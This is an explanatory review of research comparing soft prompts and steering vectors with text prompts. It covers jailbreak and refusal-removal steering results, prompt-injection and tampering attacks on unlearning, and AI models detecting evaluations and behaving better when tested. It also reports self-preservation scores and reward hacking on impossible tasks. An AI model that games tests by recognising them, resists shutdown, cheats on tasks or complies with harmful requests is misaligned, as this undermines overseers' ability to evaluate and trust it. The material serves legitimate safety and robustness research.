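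One advantage of text over a soft prompt is that we can try it on a different model. A soft prompt usually can't be transferred, because another model's embeddings have a different length or meaning. The film-review prompts from GPT-2 Large raised accuracy in all four other models tested. For example, accuracy rose from 59% to 72% in OPT-6.7B and from 53% to 63% in a T5 model with 3 billion parameters. These scores are still well below the 88% the prompts achieved in GPT-2 Large.

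### When the search beats the right answer

A soft prompt has no original text to recover, so it is hard to know whether a search has found the right words. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, studied a problem where the original prompt is known. They generated ten images from each of 100 prompts written for the image generator Stable Diffusion, then tried to recover the prompt from each image.

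They compared PEZ with greedy coordinate gradient, random token swaps and AutoDAN, which builds a prompt one token at a time and can favour readable text. All four methods searched for text with a high score from CLIP, a model that measures how well text fits an image. They used CLIP scores because generating images for every candidate prompt would have taken far too long.

Every search found text with a higher CLIP score than the original prompt. But the recovered text was less similar in meaning to the original than a caption from BLIP-2, an ordinary captioning model that does no searching. On a scale where identical meanings score 1, the caption scored 0.40, compared with 0.36 for AutoDAN, which favors readable text, and 0.35 for PEZ. PRISM, which has a vision-language model revise a prompt after looking at the images it produces, scored highest at 0.44. Its images were also the most like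 the originals, with BLIP-2 and PEZ close behind.

For a picture of a goblin, greedy coordinate gradient selected the token "criticalrole", the name of a web series about Dungeons & Dragons. The token loosely fits the image, but the original prompt didn't mention the series. Once a search finds text that scores higher than the original prompt, further improvement in the score no longer means the text is getting closer to that prompt.

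The best search method also depends on the problem. PEZ generally beat greedy coordinate gradient at recovering image prompts, but Williams and colleagues note that earlier researchers found the opposite when using the two methods to make language models comply with harmful requests.

### Text that imitates a steering vector

Akar uses a more direct target, searching for text that reproduces the activations a steering vector would produce at a few positions before the reply. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at those positions made the model answer in German on 90% of 30 test prompts. Text found by this search, run separately for each prompt, did so on 86.7%. An ordinary search for text that would make the model begin with a particular German sentence succeeded on only 36.7%, although a different opening sentence might have worked better.

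A single string for all prompts succeeded on 90% of the prompts used to find it but only 73% of new ones. Akar then had GPT-5.5 rewrite the string as readable text halfway through the search, and continued searching from the rewrite. The resulting string worked on 97% of new prompts, and on all of them in the larger model Gemma-2-9B. The unreadable string worked on only 5% of a different set of prompts in that model. Rewriting only at the end of the search gave 70%.

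The rewritten text succeeded more often than the vector it was supposed to imitate, so it can't have matched the vector on every prompt. It may have become close to an ordinary request for German, which would also explain why it transferred so well. Anyone could write that request without a search. The method would be more valuable for vectors whose effects nobody can put into words, but Akar's weaker results on refusal suggest that it may work less well for them.

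Akar also converted the text back into a steering vector by measuring how the text found for each prompt changed the activations and averaging those changes. At double strength, the new vector produced German on 80% of prompts, so most of the effect survived the conversion from vector to text and back.

### Asking the model what a soft prompt does

If the goal is only to describe a soft prompt or steering vector, the text doesn't have to work as a prompt. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) use a method called InSPEcT to have the model write a description from its own activations.

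They first run the model on the soft prompt and record the activations at one layer. Then they run the model on a list of task descriptions, such as "Identify the type of this email: spam or not spam", followed by a row of placeholder x's. At some layer, they replace the activations of the x's with the recorded ones and let the model continue. If the model processes the soft prompt as a description of a task, it should continue the list by describing that task in words.

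They tried this with soft prompts of 7 to 56 positions in two older models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For a soft prompt that classified film reviews, one description was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". To score each description, they checked how many of the task's labels it named and how many words it shared with descriptions they had prepared. The best descriptions named every label and had an overlap score of 0.8 to 0.9. Longer soft prompts and those that did their task more accurately usually got better descriptions.

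However, a soft prompt for film reviews has been optimised to make the model write "positive" or "negative", so its activations might make those words more likely whatever the model is writing. In that case, counting labels would not show whether the model is describing the soft prompt.

Other descriptions were vague or incomplete. Ramati and colleagues left one of their five tasks out of the results because both the soft prompts and the descriptions were poor. For film reviews with five ratings, the descriptions often mentioned only "good", "bad" and "neutral", omitting "great" and "terrible". This partly matched the model's behaviour, since the model labelled 40% of the "great" reviews as "good". But it labelled 55% of them correctly, so someone relying on the description would wrongly conclude that it never used "great".

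The method revealed more with soft prompts trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Some words in SNLI appear more often with certain answers, so a model can learn to rely on them. If 65% of the pairs containing a word have the answer "follows" but the model gives that answer for 70% of them, its bias is 5 percentage points.

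Ramati and colleagues asked the model which features it used for each answer, and words of this kind became more common in its descriptions as training went on. The model also tended to be biased when such a word appeared in the description, and was unbiased on average when none did. This is a better test than counting labels, because the description helps predict mistakes that nobody had asked for. But they pooled soft prompts from different stages of training, so longer training might have increased both the use of these words and the biased answers.

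InSPEcT describes a soft prompt in text but doesn't provide a replacement for it. Ramati and colleagues note that using the description as a prompt doesn't necessarily make the model answer with the right labels.

### Putting the description back into the prompt

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested descriptions this way in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word to Gemma-3-4B's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, so that using the word to ask for a kind of answer produced, for example, a flattering one. The new word is in effect a one-position soft prompt inside an ordinary sentence.

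They then asked the model twelve questions about what the word meant and had a stronger model condense the answers into an instruction. They replaced the new word with this instruction and tested it on 100 new questions. They also tested single words that the model gave as synonyms. In the table, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

| Behaviour | New word | Instruction from its description | Best synonym |
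|---|---|---|---|
| Long replies | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short replies | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence replies | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions reproduced several behaviours closely. The average slightly overstates how well they did, because the excess on wrong answers offsets part of the shortfall on "like". The instruction for wrong answers also suggested random characters, misspellings and incomplete sentences. Such replies could score highly as wrong answers without resembling those the new word produced, so even a matching score wouldn't have shown that the instruction and the new word were functionally equivalent.

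Some synonyms, which Hewitt and colleagues call "machine-only synonyms", made little sense to people but still worked. For example, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 43 sentences to 16, and the same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Machine-only synonyms reproduce part of a vector's effect but are almost useless as descriptions, which is the reverse of what InSPEcT often achieves.

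### Turning activations into text and back

Newer methods train a model specifically to describe activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations, and these models did at least as well as the best earlier methods on model-auditing tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks its own descriptions by turning them back into activations.

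A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a short explanation of it. The reconstructor estimates the original activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for explanations that lead to a small squared error in this estimate, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

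Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by comparing this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the explanation accounts for 70% of the variation. In three Claude models, the figure was 60% to 80%.

This method comes fairly close to reproducing a vector from text, but only with the help of the reconstructor. We have no reason to expect the original model to reach the same activation if we give it the explanation as a prompt. The method also rescales every activation to length 1 before training, so its explanation of a steering vector wouldn't tell us how strong the vector was.

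They also tested whether changing an explanation had the expected effect. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the explanation at the end of the first line included a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the references to rabbits with mice, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. At a high enough strength, this changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

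Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that accurate reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that it describes what the activation does. If the two copies had agreed on a numbered list of activations, for example, the explanation "number 4,817" would allow perfect reconstruction, but a reader would learn nothing from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training goal doesn't require readable text. They keep the text readable by training both copies on written summaries, then penalising the verbaliser for moving too far from that style.

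The researcher Chalnev independently developed a similar method. Its explanations could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear classifiers sorted the same activations into categories better than the explanations did.

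Šekrst and Geld's objection is weaker against the rhyme experiment, because the edited text changed the model's behaviour predictably. But they argue that such edits don't establish what the original activation represents. An activation that encodes a belief and one that encodes an instruction could both respond to the same edit.

The explanations clearly contain some real information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B guessed facts about documents, such as the writer's native language, more accurately from explanations of a few of its own activations than from the document itself. This held for almost all of the 32 ways of asking.

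But explanations also contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an explanation might correctly identify a text's subject, such as a royal dynasty, but name a king the text didn't mention. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found evidence that a verbaliser can answer from its own knowledge instead of the activation. Explanations may also leave out concepts that are in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words.

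### Describing a steering vector

A steering vector made by subtraction is harder to describe than an ordinary activation because it pushes the model away from one idea as well as towards another. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tried describing sums and differences such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which gives "queen". Most of the explanations named the target word, but few mentioned the subtracted word. A similar explanation of a steering vector would leave out the idea it pushes the model away from.

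They also used models that had been separately trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had the autoencoder explain the difference. For most of the models, the explanation revealed the word. This is a stronger test than reconstruction because the researchers could check the explanation against a known answer.

Another option is to describe a vector by its effects rather than its values. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits steering vectors into components and steers a model with each one. A judge model then compares the steered replies with unsteered ones and infers what concept the component represents. This bases the description on behaviour, but only under the instructions and steering strength used in the comparison. The judge could easily misdescribe a component that matters only in unusual situations.

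### A test for a translation

To test directly whether recovered text is functionally equivalent to the vectors, we should run the model with each on inputs that weren't used to find the text, and compare the probabilities it gives to every possible next token. Ramati and colleagues mention earlier work that looked for text with the same accuracy as a soft prompt and similar label probabilities, but most of the studies here compared only accuracy or a behaviour score.

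A soft prompt and a text prompt can be equally accurate but produce different answers on many inputs. Suppose each classifies 90 of 100 reviews correctly as positive or negative. If the two prompts make their ten mistakes each on different reviews, they disagree on 20 of the 100.

Comparing probabilities avoids this. Suppose the model answers "yes" with a probability of 90% with the original vectors, 80% with the recovered text and 30% with neither. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the vectors' probabilities is about 0.04 for the text and 0.79 for the unmodified model, so on this input the text accounts for about 95% of the difference that the vectors make. For longer replies, we can run the same reply through the model with the vectors and then with the text, and average the divergence over every token. The replies should include some written with the vectors and some with the text,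 because an unwanted behaviour added by the text may appear only in the replies written with it.

We also need a threshold for how much divergence is acceptable. Training the same soft prompt twice from different starting points gives different vectors, so the divergence between the two versions is a natural choice. If the recovered text diverges from the original no more than a second training run does, it is as good a replacement as we could reasonably ask for on the inputs tested. The test should also include inputs unrelated to the task, because that is where Turner and colleagues' "weddings" vector and the inserted word diverged.

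## What does the answer mean for attacks and defences?

A successful steering attack shows what someone with white-box access can make a model do, but not what a customer could make it do by typing. Robustness to internal attacks can sometimes carry over to text attacks. A defence that holds against every soft prompt of a certain length also holds against every text prompt of that length, but showing that a defence is this strong is extremely hard. Most of the evidence here concerns behavioural equivalence, usually measured by how often a model complies with harmful requests.

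### Resisting text but not steering

Mishra and colleagues gave 572 harmful requests to seven chat models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tried each request with no attack, with one simple text attack, and with steering that removes the model's refusal direction. They judged whether a model had refused by looking for certain phrases in its reply. The table shows how often the models complied.

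| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

Latent adversarial training teaches a model to keep refusing while an adversary changes its activations. It completely stopped the text attack on Llama-3-8B, but steering still worked on 91% of requests, so the success of steering did not predict the success of the text attack here.

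In the other six models, both attacks usually worked. But steering worked on at least 91% of requests in every model, while the text attack's success ranged from 0% to almost 100%. Because steering works nearly as well on every model, we can't use it to find out which ones are vulnerable to text.

The comparison includes only one text attack, so another might succeed against the model with latent adversarial training. It also judges replies by matching phrases, which is a crude method, as Akar's much lower success rates with a stricter classifier showed. The experiment is therefore a good counterexample to a common inference, but weak evidence that the trained model is safe from text in general.

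The steering result matters directly for open-weights models, because anyone who downloads one can change its activations. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for models whose safeguards someone has tampered with, notes that the best open-weights models are only several months behind closed ones. It measures general ability as well as refusals, because a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities may be of little use to an attacker.

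### When robustness carries over

Let h(p) be the share of harmful requests that a model complies with when we add the prompt p at some fixed place in the input. Let Tₘ be the set of text prompts with m tokens, and Sₘ the set of soft prompts with m positions. Every token's embedding is a possible soft-prompt vector, so Sₘ contains Tₘ, and

max h(p) over Tₘ ≤ max h(p) over Sₘ

If no soft prompt with ten positions can make the model comply, no ten-token text prompt in the same place can either. The same is true if no ten-position prefix can make it comply, since every soft prompt corresponds to a prefix.

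Resistance to a steering vector doesn't imply resistance to text prompts, because prompts aren't special cases of adding one vector. A model could resist a particular vector at every strength and still be vulnerable to a persuasive argument. Even testing every possible vector at one layer wouldn't be enough, because a prompt's effect on activations varies from token to token.

The argument also requires the defence to hold against every soft prompt, not just those that a search finds. Suppose the worst text prompt makes a model comply with 60% of harmful requests and the worst soft prompt with 95%. If the best soft prompt found by a search reaches only 40%, the result underestimates the danger from both. Searching over soft prompts is easier than searching over text because gradients apply directly, so a failed search over soft prompts is more reassuring than a failed search over text, but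 it doesn't prove that the defence holds.

Experience with image classifiers gives reason for caution. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that more than 9,000 papers in a decade left the problem of adversarial images largely unsolved, and gradient descent still easily finds images that fool a classifier. It also repeats security researcher Nicholas Carlini's observation that it is unclear how we would check whether someone had solved the problem for text attacks, because the attacking text is so hard to find.

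It may also be impossible to defend a useful model against every soft prompt. Kuratov and colleagues found single input vectors from which a model could reconstruct passages of hundreds of tokens. Someone who already had a harmful passage could probably find a vector that made the model recite it, but this would reveal little about the model's knowledge or its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* by optimising each attack to work on any prompt, so that it can't simply contain the answer to one question.

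Another way to make the problem manageable is to defend only against vectors within a certain distance of the original token embeddings, but the containment argument can then fail. Suppose three tokens have the embeddings (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the defence covers every vector within a distance of 1 from the first. This region contains neither of the other embeddings, so the defence guarantees nothing if an attacker replaces the first token with one of the other two. A radius of 4 would include both, but the model would then have to resist a much larger set of changes.

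Ideally, we would have a certificate covering all the relevant text. A certificate is a proof that no input in a stated set can make the model fail. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most certification methods are for conventional models such as sentence classifiers, and that researchers have done comparatively little on large generative models.

### Training against continuous attacks

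Adversarial training repeatedly finds an attack that works, then trains the model to respond correctly to it. Finding text attacks is slow, so many researchers use continuous attacks instead. In embedding-space adversarial training, the adversary changes the input vectors, while in latent adversarial training it changes activations deeper in the model.

Training a model on attacks that no user could type can help against text attacks, even without a guarantee. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports that a 2024 method by Xhonneux and colleagues considerably improved robustness to text attacks, with orders of magnitude less compute than training on text attacks.

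*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation based on a simplified, linear transformer. It derives an upper bound on the model's error under attacks on its ordinary inputs, and this bound falls when training allows larger changes to the embeddings. But real language models are far from linear, and the error itself doesn't necessarily fall when the upper bound does.

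Training may also protect against longer attacks than the model has seen. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes theoretical and experimental evidence from Fu and colleagues that the length of attack a model can resist grows with the square of the attack length used in training. If so, doubling the training length would quadruple the length the model can resist. The containment argument doesn't imply this, because it covers only prompts of the same length.

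Other results are less encouraging. *MixAT* (2025) reports that models trained on embedding or latent attacks remained vulnerable to stronger text attacks. Its method starts with text attacks and then changes their embeddings, so the model also trains on the regions around real attacks. In the example with three tokens, this is like drawing a circle around each token an attacker might use instead of only around the first. The paper reports a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness than earlier methods.

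In *SecPO* (2026), embedding-space training gave no benefit over training on a fixed set of text attacks. The experiment tested defences against prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against ten adjustable input vectors, using six combinations of settings that covered three places to put the vectors. The planted instructions then worked 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on the text attacks.

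They therefore used text attacks for the rest of the work, partly because real attackers can supply only text. By about step 30 of training against optimised text attacks, their search rarely found a working injection. However, training against the fixed text attacks had already reduced the success rate to 1.8%, so embedding-space training had little room to improve it. Embedding-space training might help more against attacks that the fixed set covers less well.

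These mixed results may be because the attacks used in training are too similar to one another. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) makes this criticism of latent adversarial training, and proposes an adversary that pushes the model from refusing to not refusing across many harmful requests. The similarity of training attacks might also help explain why steering still worked so well on Mishra and colleagues' trained model, which had learned to resist some changes to its activations but perhaps not this one. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) trains a model to refuse even when an adversary removes its refusal features. Removing these features is close to what Mishra and colleagues' steering does, so this method would be a natural addition to their comparison.

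All these defences can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score against both attacks in Mishra and colleagues' test, which used only harmful requests. Even a small increase in over-refusal can affect many users. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and training cuts compliance with these from 50% to 5% but raises refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 5%. The model then gives 45 fewer harmful replies and refuses about 4,000 more harmless requests.

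That might be worthwhile if the harmful replies are dangerous enough, but we can't judge without measuring both. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* tests robustness, over-refusal and general usefulness together, and reports that its method increased robustness without making the model less useful.

### The case for white-box tests

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors should have white-box access even to models that the public can use only through text. There are far too many possible prompts to test, so auditors without this access have to guess which ones matter. White-box access lets auditors use gradients to search much more efficiently and find strange-looking prompts that nobody would think to try. Searches on open models produced several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4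 and Claude 2.

Using gradients to find a text prompt is compatible with Mishra and colleagues' warning, which applies when auditors change the activations themselves and then report the result as a weakness to text. A user could type a prompt found with gradients, so auditors can test it directly on the deployed model.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could detect the user's politics in the model's activations, this would be stronger evidence against tailoring than apparently neutral replies.

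Their argument that resisting latent attacks gives stronger assurance about inputs is less certain for language models. The studies they cite as evidence used vision models, whose inputs are themselves continuous, so a slightly altered pixel is still a valid pixel. Slightly altering a token's embedding usually produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any token.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues in favour of black-box tests that their results accurately reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is true for the inputs tested, but auditors also need to know how the system would behave on other inputs.

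Che and colleagues studied whether attacks on a model's internals can help with this. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget hazardous biology, and saved versions at different stages of training, giving 65 models in all. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five text attacks and six tampering attacks, which changed the embeddings, activations or weights. For some of the methods, the table shows the best version's accuracy on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives about 25%.

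| Method of forgetting | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting looked almost immune to text attacks, but tampering brought back most of the lost knowledge. For a hosted model, the danger from text attacks matters more, but the table gives only a lower limit on it. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU hardly changed how much either kind of attack recovered. TAR resisted tampering best but left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

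The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a private text attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Fine-tuning could therefore give a useful, cautious estimate of what text might recover. The estimate can still be too low, because a few steps of fine-tuning don't reproduce the effect of every text prompt, as the exceptions show.

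Estimating the worst case is different from predicting which models are weakest against text. Attacks on embeddings and activations correlated with the success of the five text attacks. Correlations with the success of the institute's attack were weaker, and Che and colleagues describe only deleting some of the weights and fine-tuning on harmless text as still clearly correlated with it. Adding tampering results to text results improved predictions of the worst text attack only modestly, from a correlation of 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors. Many of the models were successive versions from the same training run, so they weren't independent.

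The evidence is thinner for refusals, the subject of Mishra and colleagues' warning. Che and colleagues tested nine models and found no clear, reliable correlation between tampering and their main text attacks, although tampering did correlate well with a private attack that unfolds over several messages. All the models in both experiments came from Llama-3-8B. A successful tampering attack is therefore a good reason to search harder for a text attack, but we can't conclude that users could do the same until we find one.

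### Steering away a model's awareness of being tested

Developers also use steering to make their own tests more realistic. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and may then behave better. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

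Anthropic has tested whether suppressing this awareness makes behaviour worse. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, its researchers steered its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with features from a sparse autoencoder and with vectors made by contrasting statements that a scenario was real with statements that it was fictional. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and sometimes gave more misaligned responses. Mishra and colleagues report a rate of 8% in one trial, but the system card they cite (a developer's report on its tests of a model) is for the older Claude 4 models.

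The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that such steering caused "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior". The model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but other results changed little. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that steering also had limited effects on that model's deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, and that the steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

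Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model might help with misuse more often in real deployment than the tests suggest. Alternatively, detecting that a request looks like a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, it would detect the same signs in real requests, and steering removes a safeguard that would still work in deployment.

### From a steered test to deployment

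Steering almost certainly puts the model in a state that no text produces, so a deployed model never enters exactly the state that developers test. But testing a steered model could still be informative if it behaves as the deployed model would.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tests this with a model whose behaviour in deployment the researchers already knew. They trained it on documents that described it as using type hints, a kind of Python annotation, during tests but not in deployment. A steering vector then suppressed its awareness of being tested and made it act as if it were deployed. So a model's behaviour in a state that text can't produce can still be a good guide to its behaviour in states that text can produce. It is still uncertain whether the same method works when a model has learned to recognise tests in some other way.

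Steering might also worsen behaviour because a large change to the activations disrupts safety training in general. Comparing the vector with random vectors of the same length can help test this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests without steering, 5% when we suppress its awareness and 4% with a random vector. Then only one of the four extra percentage points depends on the direction we chose, and the rest could come from disruption. Even without disruption, 5% wouldn't be an upper limit on misbehaviour in deployment, because real users will send requests that the tests don't include.

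When steering doesn't change a model's behaviour, the result can also be hard to interpret. Mowshowitz reports that steering Opus 4.6 reduced how often it mentioned being tested but had much less effect on its unstated awareness of being tested. The model's behaviour might therefore stay the same because it still recognises the test.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why it helps to steer in both directions. Suppressing test awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B left its self-preservation score nearly unchanged. Increasing test awareness lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%, while the share of replies with words suggesting awareness rose from 0.8% to 5.2%. This is what we would expect if awareness can affect the score but was too rare in the original test to matter much. The result may not apply to other models, because *Linear Control of Test Awareness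 Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the effect of steering test awareness on safety behaviour differed across models.

Researchers can avoid unreachable states by reading activations instead of changing them. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, an automated investigator used a natural language autoencoder to put the model's activations into words. In one simulated conversation, the model supported an emotionally dependent user over many months and behaved well, without any mention of a test, but the explanations described the exchange as a graded exercise. Text produced these activations, so they are reachable. The explanations, however, may contain false details.

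Reading activations can show how often a model recognises a test, but not how it would have behaved if it hadn't. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, Anthropic's method connected the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But according to cheema, the card contains little or no information on whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. To find out, developers have to change the model's awareness, either by steering or by rewriting the tests to look more like real use. Rewriting is harder to do well, but it keeps the model in states that a user's text can produce.

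## What does the answer mean for the control users have?

Users who can only write prompts have less convenience and reliability than users who can set a steering strength, but there is little evidence that steering can produce useful behaviour that prompts can't. Users lose more when the provider steers the model, because they can't reliably detect the steering and can only sometimes undo it with text. Nearly all the experiments covered here test behavioural equivalence, and most use small models.

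### Steering with a slider

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google research prototype designed to let ordinary users steer a chatbot. In one version, a slider from −100 to 100 sets the strength of a ready-made steering vector for a single preference, such as budget versus luxury. A second version sets the strength from users' choices between pairs of replies, and a third adjusts it when users sound dissatisfied.

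Fourteen people rated their own preferences, then used the three steered versions and an unsteered chatbot to choose things like gifts and restaurants. The correlation between their ratings and the preferences in the replies was 0.46 with the slider, 0.59 with paired choices, 0.26 with automatic adjustment and 0.11 with prompting alone. But users didn't feel significantly more satisfied or in control with any steered version than with the unsteered chatbot.

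The researchers call their prompting baseline relatively weak because users got no help describing what they wanted. The slider may have helped mainly by reminding people to state a preference. Having users enter their budget in a form and adding it to the prompt might have worked as well.

Programmers have more freedom. With the repeng library, they can make their own vectors for an open-weights model and choose the layers and strength. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) used this library. The interpretability company Goodfire has offered an interface called Ember. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) used it to search for features of Llama-3.3-70B that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic replies.

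Providers could also let customers supply soft prompts. Many software frameworks already support them, according to *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (Pape, Mavali and colleagues, 2024). But accepting any vector would allow soft-prompt attacks. A slider is safer because the provider chooses the direction and the range, which also means users can't ask for a direction the provider left out.

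### What stronger steering costs

Bao and colleagues measured how much general knowledge a model loses when steered to mention an unrelated concept. The table shows accuracy on a short version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Unsteered | Written prompt | Steering the prompt only | Steering throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.0% | 53.7% | 51.3% | 37.8% |
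| Gemma-2-9B | 74.0% | 62.1% | 56.2% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 63.8% | 59.2% | 39.2% |

The written prompt did the least damage in every model. Steering throughout worked best against text that told the model to drop the concept, but it also did the most damage. Reducing its strength to 80% or 50% didn't remove this trade-off.

A control can also have effects that its label doesn't describe. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues showing that a vector can have the intended effect on some inputs but a weaker effect, no effect or even the opposite effect on others, so a slider marked "polite" might make some replies ruder. The paper itself is about a broader side effect, in which steering makes a model misbehave in ways unrelated to the vector's purpose.

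### Preferences that text fails to enforce

The best argument for internal controls is that they can keep working when text in the conversation encourages the opposite behavior. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) studied models that cheat on impossible tasks. A rule in the system message reduced cheating about as much as several kinds of steering did, but one extra sentence in the user's message undid most of the reduction. The researchers conclude that steering is more robust. However, they didn't test steering with that sentence added, so the comparison shows only that the written rule was fragile.

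*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) directly compared steering with system prompts, using 20 rules like those system prompts contain. When user text tried to get the model to break a rule, steering enforced the rule more reliably than the system prompt in all four models. The system prompt failed more often in larger models, which are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. But in Gemma-3-12B, repeating the system prompt after a long attack worked about as well as steering, so some of steering's advantage came from the system prompt's position before the attack.

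This robustness could benefit users. Someone who never wants to see graphic violence might prefer a setting that the text of a web page can't switch off. But it also lets a provider override what a user asks for. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, asked three models for code in one language or library while steering them towards another. Steering often overrode the request, especially towards common choices such as Python and NumPy. It was less reliable for rarer ones such as Boost and CuPy, and in a separate test, very strong steering made the output repetitive or incomplete.

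Steering can't necessarily satisfy both sides in such a conflict. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) studied prompts with two sets of instructions where the model followed only one. Steering could make the model follow the other set instead, but it didn't make it follow both.

### Noticing that a model is steered

A user who suspects steering could ask the model about it. But if steering makes the word "bread" more likely, the model may say "bread" without having detected anything unusual. The main test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore required the model to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept.

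Pearson-Vogel and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then stopped steering and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with steering and 0.2% without. When they added a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, the probability rose to 39.9% with steering and 0.8% without.

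Suppose a provider steers one conversation in ten. With the document, a "yes" raises the probability of steering from 10% to about 85%, but a "no" lowers it only to about 6%. Without the document, a "yes" raises it only to about 14%.

Users also wouldn't know which wording to trust. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document cut the average accuracy on steered and unsteered conversations from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. To find wording that works, a user would need steered and unsteered copies of the model to test it on.

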